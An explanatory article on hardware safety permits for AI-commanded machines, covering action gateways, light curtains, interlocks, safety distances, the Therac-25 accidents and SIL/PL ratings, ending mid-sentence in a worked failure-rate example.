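# Safety permits from hardware controllers for actions commanded by AI

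## The parts of the system and what a permit does

A safety permit is a signal or message from a machine's safety controller that the controller's conditions for a given action are currently met. The safety controller is certified hardware, such as a safety relay or a safety PLC (a version of the programmable logic controller, the standard industrial computer, built for safety functions). It reads protective devices such as light curtains and guard doors, and it can stop the machine without relying on any other computer. Permits now matter for AI because AI agents, programs built on language models that choose and carry out their own steps toward a goal, have begun to operate robots, laboratory instruments and lasers. An action gateway usually sits between the agent and the device. Every request from the agent must pass through this software, which can allow, hold or refuse it. Engineers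 can set the gateway to hold a request until the safety controller responds.

In one example, a robot arm in a fenced cell picks parts from a tray and places them in a fixture. The fence has one gap, the loading opening, where a worker sets down fresh trays. A light curtain, which is a row of light beams, spans the gap and switches off the machine's enabling outputs when something interrupts it. An AI agent that runs the production schedule sends a request to start a pick-and-place move.

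Apart from the agent, this is an ordinary layout. ABB, the Swiss-Swedish automation company, describes a very similar one in a programming example for one of its safety controllers. A light curtain guards the gate where material enters, and the safety program may mute the curtain (ignore it on purpose) only while material passes through. The operator enters through a separate safety door. The ordinary application controls the process inside the cell, and the safety circuit enables it.

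### Two paths to the motor

That division of labour gives the cell two separate chains of cause and effect:

*Command path:* AI agent → action gateway → machine controller → drive → motion

*Safety path:* light curtain → safety controller → drive power

The command path begins with the agent's software. Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, a specification for AI agents that operate physical devices, is a fair example of this part of the system. It opened as a research preview in 2026. A standard driver translates between the computer and the device, using a few simple commands such as "read" (get the temperature) and "write" (set the temperature). Starting the pick-and-place move would be a "write" command. The agent can also chain commands in a code file, which then runs without the agent reasoning at every step. A gateway therefore has to check each command as it leaves for the device,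 because checking only the agent's decision to run the file would leave the commands in it unchecked.

If the gateway lets the request through, the request goes to the ordinary machine controller, which may be a PLC or the robot's own controller. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, describes the robot controller in its technical manual as a computer that takes in sensor signals and sends commands to the arm and to the end-effector, the gripper or other tool on the arm's wrist. The controller works out the motion and commands the drives, which power the motors that move the arm.

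Software along this path can also impose limits. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude to work with factory and lab hardware*, a vendor can specify in the device's file the speeds and angles at which an AI may move a heavy arm. These limits are useful, but they can be defeated by a wrong setting, a bug, or a command that reaches the machine controller by another route.

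The safety path starts at the loading opening. When a worker reaches in and interrupts a beam of the light curtain, the curtain switches off its outputs, and the safety controller then switches off its own. In the circuit shown in ManualsLib's *Entering detection and existence detection circuit 1*, the safety controller controls a set of contactors, heavy switches that connect and disconnect the robot's power supply. The contactors open and the robot stops. This sequence doesn't pass through the gateway or the agent, so it would work the same way if the server that hosts them were switched off. The circuit also includes a laser scanner, because a light curtain detects someone crossing it but not someone already standing behind it.

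Robots have comparable chains inside them. ABB's manual for the IRB 6400R, a large industrial arm, describes two electrical safety chains, each with several switches. All the switches must be closed before the motors can receive power. If any switch opens, the motors lose power and the brakes come on.

Engineers could instead have the safety device tell the robot's program to stop. This would be gentler on the machinery, but the stop could fail if the program itself had gone wrong. The magazine Occupational Health & Safety (2018) reported that an interlocked gate can interrupt the computer program, the control circuit or the motor's primary power, and that interrupting the primary power is the generally accepted choice.

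### Where the paths meet

The two paths meet at the output that enables the motors. The automation industry association PLCopen sets out the rule for joining them in PLCopen's *Safety Software Technical Specification* (2023). The ordinary application may read the safety inputs. In the other direction, an ordinary signal can never connect directly to a safe output; it can only pass through a logical AND with a safety signal. One of the standard software blocks in the specification, SF_OutControl, does this job. Leaving aside its start-up conditions, it computes

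output = (request from the ordinary application) AND (enable from the safety application)

so the motors are enabled in one of the four possible combinations and disabled in the other three. The agent's request is necessary for the move and never sufficient. A fault on the command path can lose a move, or command a wrong one, but it cannot produce motion while the safety enable is off. The one-way reading right is also what makes a permit possible, since the ordinary side can pass the state of the curtain on to a gateway without gaining any power over it.

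PLCopen links the block to two standards. IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, allows an operation to start only when the relevant safety functions and protective measures are in place and working, with some listed exceptions. ISO 13849-1, on the safety-related parts of machine controls, gives a safety stop priority over a stop for operational reasons.

Timing matters as well as logic. Phoenix Contact's *Additional signal sequence diagrams* trace the same kind of block through an emergency stop, in a setting that demands a fresh start afterwards:

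1. The machine is running, with the ordinary request and the safety enable both on.
2. Someone presses the emergency stop. The safety enable drops and the output goes off immediately, although the ordinary controller is still signalling "running".
3. Someone releases the emergency stop and the safety enable returns. The output stays off, and the block reports an error, because the ordinary controller never withdrew its request.
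4. The ordinary controller withdraws the request and then makes it again. Only now does the output come back on.

Suppose the agent in the cell has requested a move and a worker reaches in. When the worker's arm comes out again, the old request does not take effect, and something on the command path has to issue a new one. An engineer can instead choose a setting in which a standing request takes effect as soon as the remaining conditions hold, but PLCopen permits this only where no hazardous situation can arise at start-up. Anyone who connects an agent to an existing machine should find out which setting it uses, because an agent or gateway that leaves its requests standing may restart the robot under the second setting.

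### Safety functions and their ratings

A safety function is a defined protective reaction whose failure would raise the risk of harm, such as stopping the robot when something breaks the light curtain. The condition it brings about is called the safe state, usually with drive power off. Cutting power to the motors at once is a category 0 stop under IEC 60204-1, and the ABB cell stops this way after any safety demand or error. The motors can also stay powered, as in the monitored standstill that OSHA describes for robots that share space with people. During this standstill, the arm holds still, and any movement inside the guarded space triggers an immediate stop.

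An interlock is a device or piece of logic that prevents or stops a hazardous motion unless a stated condition holds. A familiar example is a switch that keeps a robot off while a guard door is open.

Two scales grade how reliably a safety function must work. The safety integrity level, or SIL, runs from 1 to 4 and comes from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. The performance level, or PL, runs from a to e and comes from ISO 13849-1. On both scales, a higher level means a lower tolerated rate of dangerous failure, and machinery never requires more than SIL 3. The rating applies to the safety function and the hardware that performs it, so gateway software that reads a signal from a SIL 3 controller is not itself rated SIL 3.

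### Permissive, interlock and trip

Control engineers also sort conditions by when they apply. A permissive is a condition that must be true for a machine to start. In the cell, "the fixture is empty" is a sensible permissive because it must be true when the move begins, and the move itself makes it false. Rockwell Automation's *Process Permissives (PPERM)* describes a ready-made instruction that gathers up to 32 such conditions and ignores them once the equipment is energized.

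An interlock is a condition that must stay true for a machine to keep running. If the gripper uses suction, the vacuum must last for the whole move, or the arm will throw the part. The companion instruction in Rockwell Automation's *Process Interlocks (PINTLK)* can prevent a start, as a permissive does, but it also keeps checking afterwards and stops the equipment when a condition fails. The sample code uses two conditions, coolant pressure and a light curtain, to protect a motor that grinds wood for pulp.

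A trip forces the safe state, whatever the rest of the control system is doing, and normally holds it until someone resets the machine. The broken light curtain in the robot cell causes a trip.

Beckhoff's *Locking*, a page in the German control manufacturer's documentation, shows how close these ideas lie in practice. It gives a controlled object, such as a valve or motor, three locks:

- **Permit** is a release for switching requests. Without it, an operator can still work the object, but once the object has gone to its safety position it accepts no further requests.
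- **Interlock** withdraws the release and also drives the object to its safety position.
- **Protect** does the same as Interlock and then stays in force until someone acknowledges it with a reset.

The signals work the opposite way from what their names suggest. A value of 0 means "Permit active", but here that means the lock is active and there is no permission. This is confusing, but it has the advantage that the object locks if the signal drops to 0. The documentation lists these inputs as readable but not writable over OPC UA, a common protocol for industrial data. A gateway connected that way could read the lock's status and report it to an agent, but could not lift the lock.

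An accident in OSHA's manual shows what the reset on Protect is for. A service worker cleaned the reflector of a photobeam while the robot was in automatic mode. Cleaning restored the sensor's signal while the worker was still in the way, so the robot resumed its programmed path and struck the worker. For robot cells, the Association for Advancing Automation's *Safety Light Curtains and Robotic Work Cells* therefore calls for a controller that latches off when someone crosses the curtain and stays off until a manual reset.

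Protect behaves like a trip, but that does not make it a certified one. Beckhoff's three locks use the ordinary true-or-false data type, whereas PLCopen reserves a separate type, SAFEBOOL, for safety signals. The interlocks in the Rockwell Automation instruction are also ordinary logic. The plant's engineers can mark some of them as bypassable, and maintenance staff then choose which of those to bypass. Such interlocks are reasonable for coolant pressure but not for protecting someone's arm, so the worker at the loading opening needs a trip from the safety controller.

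A permit that a gateway checks before sending a command works as a permissive: it is needed to start the move but has no effect after the command is sent. If the worker reaches in a quarter of a second later, only the trip can protect them.

### Three uses of the word "permit"

In machine control, a permit is often an electrical enabling signal, as with the closed safety chains in the ABB robot. The signal is either present or absent at every instant, and motion stops when the signal is lost.

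A permit can also be a message that answers a gateway's request. The message describes the machine as it was when the safety controller sent it, and it can arrive late or get lost. If no answer comes, what the gateway does depends on whether the permit is advisory or mandatory.

The oldest use is the maintenance permit-to-work, a written document. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) explains in *Why are permit to work systems important?* that the permit states exactly what work people will do and when, and which parts are safe, and that those doing the job sign it to show they understand the risks. Typical jobs are welding, entering a vessel and cutting into pipes that carry hazardous substances. The document has no connection to the machine's circuits. HSE warns that issuing a permit "does not, by itself, make a job safe", and this applies equally to the gateway's message.

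The quickest way to tell which kind of permit a manual or a piece of agent software refers to is to ask what happens if the permit disappears in the middle of a move. The motors stop if the permit is an enabling signal, but if it is a message, the move continues unless something else stops it.

### Asking for motion and allowing it

The message permit tells the gateway whether to ask for motion. The safety controller decides whether motion is physically possible. In the robot cell, the two can disagree in several ways:

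- The permit arrives, and then the worker reaches in. The gateway is working from old information and sends the command anyway. The safety controller cuts the power.
- The gateway has a bug and sends the command without any permit while the worker's arm is in the curtain. The power is already off, and nothing moves.
- The curtain is clear but the network loses the permit. If the gateway insists on one, the plant loses a move and nobody gets hurt.

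If the safety controller works correctly in all of these cases, the permit is useful mostly for keeping operation orderly. Without it, the gateway would send start commands to a machine with no power, and the agent would have to guess the cause from the resulting faults, perhaps retrying until the power came back. The permit lets the gateway hold the request and tell the agent that a person is at the loading opening.

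The safety controller checks the curtain, the doors and the emergency stop before it issues a permit, but it does not check whether the move is sensible. If the agent asks the robot to place a part in a fixture that is already full, and the safety conditions are met, the controller issues the permit, the motors have power, and the arm drives one part into another. The ordinary permissives in the machine controller or the gateway's own rules must prevent such a collision.

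## Hardwired interlocks and light curtains, and the Therac-25 accidents

Before programmable safety controllers existed, engineers built the whole safety path from switches, relays, springs and wire, and many machines still rely on such circuits alone. These circuits can fail in only a limited number of ways, so an engineer can work out what the machine would do in each case.

### The punch press and the photocell

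Punch press operators often place the metal by hand just before the ram comes down on it. Early guards swept across the front of the press on every stroke and knocked the operator's hands away. In *Safety device*, a 1932 US patent application, Mcmaster complained that these guards hit operators' wrists when the operators were in no danger, so operators quietly removed the guards.

The patent replaces the sweeping guard with a beam of light across the front of the dies and a photocell on the far side. If a hand blocks the beam while the ram is descending, relays open a contactor, which cuts the current to the motor and to an electromagnet on the brake. A spring constantly pushes the brake on and only the magnet holds it off, so the spring stops the press when the current is cut.

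The spring also applies the brake if the mains fail or the wire to the magnet breaks, because the press needs electricity to run but not to stop. However, one of the relays needs current to open the contactor. If the wire to its coil broke, the press would run normally, the beam could no longer stop it, and nobody would notice until a hand was under the ram. Much of a modern light curtain's design is meant to expose hidden faults like this.

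According to the company history of SICK, the sensor maker founded by the German engineer Erwin Sick, he showed a wooden model of a light curtain at an inventors' fair in Munich in July 1951 and presented the first marketable version in Hanover in 1952. The idea of stopping a press with a beam of light is older still, as the 1932 patent shows. Some accounts date the light curtain to a patent application Sick made in 1972, which is about twenty years too late.

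*A Safety Engineering Assessment of the Light Curtain -- Power Press System* (Barash, 1982) describes a 1953 light curtain that also started the press. The slide stopped when a hand entered the curtain and came down again when the hand left. This made the work fast, and West Germany and Sweden permitted it. US rules at the time let a curtain stop a mechanical press but not start one. On a press that starts this way, a clear curtain is a command as well as a permission, so a fault that makes the curtain look clear can bring the slide down on a hand. A 1961 West German regulation required safety curtains to check themselves for faults.

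### How a light curtain stops a machine

At the loading opening of the robot cell, a modern curtain works like this:

1. A transmitter on one side of the opening sends out infrared beams one after another, pulsed at a set frequency. The receiver on the other side responds only to that pattern, which keeps stray light from standing in for a missing beam.
2. While every beam arrives, the curtain holds two separate outputs on, typically at 24 volts. These are its OSSDs, or output signal switching devices. Pilz's *OSSD definition* gives the meaning in the standard EN 61496-1: the part of the protective equipment that goes to the off state when the sensing device responds.
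3. A worker's arm interrupts a beam, and both outputs drop to 0 volts. The loss of either one is enough for the safety controller to open the contactors and cut drive power.
4. Before the next start, the controller checks that the contactors really opened. Each has an auxiliary contact that closes only when the main contacts are open. If the main contacts have welded together, the auxiliary contact stays open and the controller refuses to restart.

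Because 24 volts means "clear" and 0 volts means "stop", most wiring damage stops the robot. A cut cable, a loose plug and a dead power supply all give the safety controller the same 0-volt signal as an arm in the light curtain. This design causes some unnecessary stops.

A short circuit is more dangerous. If a crushed cable lets an output wire touch a 24-volt wire, the safety controller keeps receiving 24 volts even when the curtain switches that output off. The curtain checks for this by switching each output off at intervals, too briefly for the contactors to react, and reading the voltage back. If the voltage does not dip, something else is feeding the wire, and the curtain reports a fault. It tests the two outputs at different times so that it can also detect a short circuit between them. If such an output is wired to an ordinary input so that a gateway can read it, a fast input will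 probably record these dips as interruptions.

Some of these protections don't come with the light curtain. IEC standard 62046 lists muting, restart interlocks and the monitoring of external devices such as contactors as optional functions of the machine's control system, so someone has to decide to include them. The machine must also be suitable for a light curtain. Leuze's *Electro-sensitive protective devices* requires that dangerous movements can be stopped at any point in the process, and that people can reach the danger only through the protective field. Barash called for presses to have a clutch that can disconnect the crankshaft at any point in the stroke.

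### Reset and muting

When the arm leaves the field, the outputs can switch back on automatically or stay off until someone presses a button. A light curtain manual, in the chapter that begins with *8.1 Automatic operation*, always requires the button where a person could pass through the field and stand undetected behind it. The button must be outside the hazardous area, in a place with a clear view of the area and out of reach of anyone inside. DigiKey's *Specification and Use of Muting Functions on Light Curtains* points out that this forces people to leave the area before they can restart the machine.

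ISO 13855, the standard on where to place safeguards, has become stricter about keeping the reset device out of reach from the danger zone. The old edition only said that the device must not be accessible from the zone, but engineers must now calculate the distance, as Controls, Drives & Automation reports. The person who presses the reset button vouches that the zone is empty. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), counts the button among controls that need "deliberate human action" and can immediately increase the risk.

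Wieland Electric combines the curtain with muting sensors so that it is muted only while material passes. Engineers usually place at least two of these sensors so that a pallet covers both at once and a walking person does not. They also set a time limit after which the curtain takes effect again. The 1932 press similarly used a rotating contact on the crankshaft to make the beam effective only during the ram's descent, because the upstroke could hardly hurt anyone.

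Muting would be a mistake at the robot cell's loading opening because the worker sets down the trays by hand. An arm comes through with every tray, so no arrangement of sensors could let in the tray without the arm.

### The safety distance

A light curtain doesn't hold anyone back, so the machine has to stop before the person arrives. OSHA (1977) accepted curtains on exactly this condition. The distance follows from how far someone can get in the time available. Let K be the speed of approach and T the time from the interruption of the field until the danger is over. In that time the person covers K × T. Part of the hand may also have slipped between the beams before the curtain responded, and C stands for this extra distance. The curtain must therefore be at least

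S = K × T + C

from the danger. T includes the whole chain: the curtain's reaction, the safety controller, the contactors and the braking of the machine itself.

This is the formula of the 2010 edition of ISO 13855. SICK's *From theory to safe implementation* traces the standard back to EN 999 from 1998 and dates the third edition to 21 November 2024. The new formula, as Drives and Controls give it, is S = (K × T) + DDS + Z. Most of the change is in the names:

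| Quantity | 2010 edition | 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|
| S | minimum distance | separation distance |
| T | overall system stopping performance | overall system response time |
| Distance covered before the device responds | C, intrusion distance | DDS, reaching distance |
| Further allowances | no separate term | Z, supplemental distance factors |

Some of the changes affect the result. T now ends when the machine has achieved the intended reduction in risk, even if parts are still moving. Z includes allowances such as measurement tolerances. Engineers must also account for any movement of the danger point relative to the person after the interruption, such as when a robot arm swings toward the opening as it brakes.

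For curtains that detect objects of 40 mm or smaller, the 2010 edition sets K at 2,000 mm/s, the speed of a reaching hand. If the resulting distance exceeds 500 mm, the engineer may recalculate with 1,600 mm/s, a walking speed, but the distance must still be at least 500 mm. C is 8 × (d − 14) mm, where d is the curtain's resolution in millimetres, meaning the size of the smallest object it reliably detects. A curtain with 14 mm resolution detects a finger, so C is zero. At 30 mm resolution, C is 128 mm.

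Suppose the robot cell has a 14 mm curtain and a total stopping time of 0.2 s. Then

S = 2,000 × 0.2 + 0 = 400 mm

and the worker can stand at the curtain and put a tray in place. With the same speeds and reaching distance, the 2024 formula gives 400 mm plus whatever Z the device requires.

Now suppose an engineer routes the stop through the action gateway, so that the power goes off only after a software answer that takes 2 s. T rises to 2.2 s. The distance is far above 500 mm, so the walking speed applies:

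S = 1,600 × 2.2 + 0 = 3,520 mm

or about 3.5 m. Nobody can load a tray by hand from there. In Barash's judgement, hand feeding becomes uncomfortable, difficult or impossible beyond 20 inches, about half a metre. If the engineer left the curtain at 400 mm instead, a hand could reach the robot 0.2 s after breaking the beam, and the robot would keep moving for another 2 s.

This still assumes that the answer never takes longer than 2 s. ISO defines a device's response time as a maximum, and an ordinary server doesn't guarantee one, because the network can stall or the program can crash. Without an upper limit on T, the formula gives no distance, so a gateway cannot be part of the protective path. The same wait is harmless on the command path, because the robot stands still until the answer comes and the plant loses only two seconds of production.

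The distances from ISO's formula allow for walking and reaching but not for running, jumping or falling, and they apply to people aged 14 and over. They also don't cover radiation or ejected material, so a curtain at the calculated distance from a laser cutter protects a hand from the moving head but not anyone's eyes from the beam.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), whose designers moved much of the protection from hardware into software. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it massively overdosed six patients, at least three of whom died from the effects. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents. The standard account, Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), draws on lawsuits and the files of US and Canadian regulators. It leaves the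 exact cause of three of the overdoses open.

The Therac-25 treated patients with electrons or X-rays. For electron treatment, magnets scanned a weak electron beam across the treatment area. For X-ray treatment, the machine fired a beam with roughly 100 times the current at a metal target, and a cone-shaped filter spread and weakened the resulting X-rays. A turntable held the equipment for both modes and a mirror for the lamp that staff used to position patients. The main danger was that the machine would fire the strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position.

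The older Therac-20 had independent circuits to monitor the scanning of the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks to prevent unsafe operation of the rest of the machine. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these on the Therac-25. The Therac-25's software positioned the turntable and checked its position using signals from three small switches.

In March 1986 an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed that the prescription called for electrons, and corrected the entry within eight seconds. The software had already begun to set the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds. Because of a misplaced flag, it checked for edits only at the start of that period, so it missed the correction and left the beam at its X-ray settings. Another part of the program read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position, but no part compared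 the beam settings with the turntable position.

The patient received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads (an older unit of radiation dose) in less than a second, instead of the prescribed 180. The beam had overwhelmed the chambers that measured it, so the console showed too low a dose and the message "Malfunction 54". The operator pressed the "proceed" key, as she normally did when the machine paused, and the beam came on again. The man died five months later. In April the same operator made the same quick correction for another patient, who died within three weeks. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her until they could reproduce the fault. AECL's engineers could reproduce it only after he explained how fast they had to type.

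A different fault caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. During setup, a routine ran several hundred times and added 1 to a variable on each pass. Any nonzero value triggered a check of the turntable's position. But the variable was a single byte, which can count only to 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed "set" at one of those moments. The beam came on at full energy with the turntable still in the lamp position, and the patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

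A light curtain's outputs drop to zero to stop the machine, so a lost signal also stops it. The Therac-25 program instead used zero to indicate that everything was in order, and a counter could reach zero by accident when it overflowed.

The Therac-20's software also contained the fault behind the Tyler accidents, but its hardware circuits kept the beam from turning on, and nobody was hurt. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that fuses and breakers on the Therac-20 tripped whenever a new class of students began to use it. After the Tyler accidents, he traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing the settings. The Therac-20 and Therac-25 differed in other ways too, but few accidents provide such direct evidence that an independent interlock can prevent injuries.

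### What changed after the accidents

AECL first responded to the Tyler fault by writing to clinics, telling them to remove the cap of the "cursor up" key and tape its contacts open. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found the letter inadequate and demanded a full correction plan. After the second Yakima overdose, an FDA official wrote that he was not convinced the software was free of other faults that could cause serious injury. The agency then insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable, and AECL had to advise clinics to stop routine treatment in the meantime.

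The final plan of July 1987 included:

- a hardware circuit, independent of the software, that shuts off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation
- a position sensor on the turntable that shows operators exactly where it stands
- an interlock that allows X-ray mode only with the target and filter in place
- a full suspension of treatment after any dose-measurement fault, so that operators have to re-enter every setting
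- corrections for the known software faults and 23 other software changes.

A consultant had recommended the position sensor in September 1985, before four of the six overdoses, but AECL had not installed it. The suspension rule ended the habit of pressing "proceed" after a pause. In Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, an operator had retried each time the machine paused because the display showed that the patient had received no dose. An AECL technician later estimated the actual dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads. Canadian regulators asked for suspensions after that accident, but AECL only lowered the number of retries from five to three. An AI agent programmed to retry after a pause would do the same as the operator, but faster.

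### What the investigators concluded about software

Leveson and Turner advise keeping the standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control. They argue that no single software error should be able to cause a catastrophe, and that correcting one error doesn't make a system safe because "there is always another software bug". They also criticize AECL's risk figures. In its 1983 analysis, AECL assigned the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ but left programming errors out of the calculation.

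Leveson and Turner blame the accidents on AECL's failure to follow up reports, its poor software engineering and its overconfidence, as well as on the software itself. If software alone had caused the accidents, they reason, engineers would have to write perfect software or keep software out of such machines, and they reject both conclusions as too pessimistic. They also accept that software can help protect against software errors. The accidents therefore count against designs in which the same program issues a command and provides the only check on it, but not against safety controllers merely because they run programs.

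Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, found that designers of aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants were still often replacing hardware interlocks with software. She also stressed that nearly all software-related accidents come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors like those in the Therac-25. A gateway can therefore follow its specification and still send a dangerous command if the specification omits a condition. A good record in one system also does not show that software is safe in another. Much of the Therac-25's code had run on the Therac-20, where the hardware made its faults harmless. Similarly, a gateway may have a clean record at one robot cell only because the safety controller there stopped every dangerous command.

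## How SIL 3 and PL e are established

No other protection backs up the safety controller, so engineers need more than a record without failures to trust it. The SIL 3 and PL e ratings are based on both rules for how to build the circuit and a calculated failure rate.

### From circuit rules to failure rates

In 1996 the European standard EN 954-1 sorted safety circuits into five categories, B and 1 to 4, by their structure and by what they do when a part fails. It did not cover how often parts fail. ISO adopted it in 1999 as the first edition of ISO 13849-1. IEC 61508, whose first parts appeared in 1998, instead limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously and gives the designer more freedom over the structure.

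ISO 13849-1 added failure rates in 2006 but kept the categories. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a guide from the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, calls this a "balancing-act". IEC 62061 applies IEC 61508 to machinery, so machine builders have two standards for much the same job. IEC proposed merging them in 2011, but the ISO committee abandoned the work in 2015. About 90% of the 715 people surveyed for that project used ISO 13849-1.

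ISO 13849-1 is in its fourth edition, from 2023, which added a chapter on software requirements. IEC 62061 dates from 2021, and in March 2026 IEC published a version that includes the 2024 and 2026 amendments. IEC 61508 is still in its second edition, from 2010. Voting on the third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the likely publication date.

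### The bands

Both scales start from the number of dangerous failures per hour, usually written PFH. A dangerous failure stops the safety function from working when someone needs it, or makes it less likely to work. If the light curtain's outputs switch off for no reason, the robot stops and the plant loses some production, but this is a safe failure and does not count toward PFH.

| Dangerous failures per hour | PL | SIL |
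|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | a | none |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | b | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c | 1 |
| 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | d | 2 |
| 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | e | 3 |

At the highest failure rate SIL 3 allows, a safety function fails dangerously about once in ten million hours, or 1,140 years. No machine lasts that long, but in a fleet of 1,140 machines running day and night, the function would fail dangerously on about one machine each year.

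An hourly failure rate suits a function that people use often. An emergency shutdown in a chemical plant may sit unused for years, so it is better judged by how likely it is to fail when needed. IEC 61508 uses this measure, the probability of failure on demand, for functions needed no more than once a year. SIL 3 requires a probability from 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³.

The probability grows between tests because a hidden fault can develop at any time and remains until a test reveals it. Suppose hidden dangerous faults arise at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour and a technician tests the function once a year (every 8,760 hours). The probability rises from near zero to about 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ just before the next test, with an average of 4.4 × 10⁻⁴. The average lies in the SIL 3 band for rarely used functions, whereas 10⁻⁷ on the hourly scale is only SIL 2, so a SIL figure is incomplete unless the scale is also given.

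Machinery standards rate practically every safety function on the hourly scale. The worker in the robot cell breaks the light curtain with every tray, but even a guard door that may stay shut for more than a year counts as frequently used. To compensate, IEC requires relays, contactors and similar parts to be tested at least monthly for SIL 3 and at least yearly for SIL 2 wherever hidden faults could otherwise accumulate.

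### Categories and component reliability

Before calculating anything, the designer has to decide which level the function needs. Hauke and colleagues reduce this to three questions: whether the injury could be permanent, whether the person is in the danger zone for long or often (for instance, more than once every fifteen minutes), and whether the person could still get out of the way. If a fast arm can crush the hand of a worker who loads trays every few minutes and has no time to dodge, the function needs PL e.

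Many robots need a lower level than SIL 3 or PL e. According to Texas Instruments' *Designing functional safety architectures for industrial robots* (2022), the then-current edition of the robot standard ISO 10218-1 required PL d with a Category 3 structure, or SIL 2 with tolerance of one hardware fault.

The category limits what the function can reach, however good its components are:

| Category | Structure | Highest PL |
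|---|---|---|
| B | one channel of suitable components | b |
| 1 | one channel of well-tried components | c |
| 2 | one channel, checked at intervals by test equipment | d |
| 3 | no single fault disables the function | e |
| 4 | as Category 3, and a build-up of undetected faults does not disable it either | e |

A channel is one complete route from sensor to power switch, and Categories 3 and 4 normally use two. A PLC or microprocessor is too complex to count as "well-tried", however long it has been on the market.

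Component reliability is expressed as the mean time to dangerous failure (MTTFD). This is an average, so it does not guarantee how long any particular part will last. Hauke and colleagues give three classes for a channel: low (3 to 10 years), medium (10 to 30) and high (30 to 100). A channel with an MTTFD below 3 years does not qualify even for PL a. If the manufacturer supplies only a mean time to failure of any kind, the engineer may assume that half of all failures are dangerous, which makes the MTTFD twice that figure.

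Outside Category 4, the method counts no more than 100 years for a channel, even if the data sheet promises 400. The reciprocal of the mean time is the failure rate, and 100 years is 876,000 hours, so the best rate for a single untested channel is

1 / 876,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

This is PL c. To reach PL e, the designer needs a second channel and a way to detect when either channel has failed.

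### Diagnostics and shared causes

Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that automatic tests detect. Coverage below 60% is classed as none, 60% to below 90% as low, 90% to below 99% as medium, and 99% or more as high. Category 4 requires high coverage. Using auxiliary contacts to detect a welded contactor is a typical diagnostic measure.

After detecting a fault, the system must bring the machine to a safe state in time. It must also test often enough. For a single tested channel, Hauke and colleagues consider it sufficient to test 100 times as often as the safety function is demanded. With two channels, the test has to find a fault in one channel before the other fails, which leaves far more time. A contactor that sticks closed usually goes undetected until something tries to open it. At the loading opening this happens many times a day, but on a rarely opened maintenance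 door a stuck contactor could go unnoticed for months.

Two channels help only if they fail separately. Heat, a voltage surge or dirt can disable both at once, which is a common-cause failure. Engineers describe its share of a channel's dangerous failures by a factor β. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two channels fails dangerously at 10⁻⁶ per hour and that a monthly test finds any failure. The rate at which both fail independently within the same month of 730 hours is about

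(10⁻⁶)² × 730 ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

A β of 2% adds 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, nearly thirty times as much. A β of 10% adds 10⁻⁷, which alone rules out PL e. Adding a third channel that shares the same weakness would hardly reduce these figures.

Since nobody can measure β reliably on a new design, ISO 13849-1 uses a points list. Protection against contamination and electromagnetic interference earns 25 points, different technologies in the two channels 20, physical separation of their signal paths 15, and training the designers 5. A design needs at least 65 of the 100 points for Categories 2 to 4, and a partly implemented measure earns none. The simplified method equates 65 points with a β of 2%. This is a rough judgement, and the seemingly precise calculated failure rates depend on it.

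### Faults that no failure rate covers

The calculation so far covers random hardware failures, such as a worn contact. Systematic failures have a definite cause in the specification, design, manufacture or use of the equipment, and they recur whenever that cause recurs. The Therac-25's counter overflow was a systematic failure. Every copy of the program contained the fault from the start, and replacing the machine's hardware would not have removed it.

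IEC acknowledges that engineers usually cannot quantify resistance to such failures precisely. IEC 61508 instead grades the rigour of the work, including specification, reviews, testing and control of changes, and gives each component a systematic capability from SC 1 to SC 4. The component with the lowest capability limits the whole function. A function reaches SIL 3 only if its failure rate, hardware structure and systematic capability all meet the requirements for that level.

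### What a SIL 3 certificate covers

A safety function typically begins with detecting an event and ends with the machine's reaction. A safety controller by itself can neither detect a person nor stop a machine, so it cannot have a SIL in the full sense. "SIL 3" on its certificate means that engineers may use it in functions up to SIL 3 if they follow the conditions in its manual. The 2021 edition of IEC 62061 therefore uses the term "maximum SIL" for a subsystem.

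If a builder connects a SIL 3 controller to a light curtain suitable only for PL c, the stopping function is at most PL c. Each safety function also has its own rating. The same controller may stop the robot at PL e when someone interrupts the curtain and at PL d when someone opens the maintenance door, because the door has a simpler switch. Even a PL e function will fail to protect the worker if the curtain is too close to the robot.

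### The sum for the robot cell

Assume the following values for the stop at the loading opening. They are illustrative and do not come from any product.

| Part of the function | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| Light curtain | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Safety controller | 0.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Contactors | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Total | 4.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

The rates are added because a failure of any one of the three parts disables the stop. The contactors' rate already includes the effect of having two sets. The total lies within the band for SIL 3 and PL e and corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 2,850 years. The contactors account for more than half of the total, so a better controller would do little to lower it.

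Now suppose that an engineer routes the stop signal through the action gateway, and that the gateway fails to pass it on at an assumed rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. That is roughly one failure in fourteen months of continuous running, which would be respectable for ordinary server software. The total becomes

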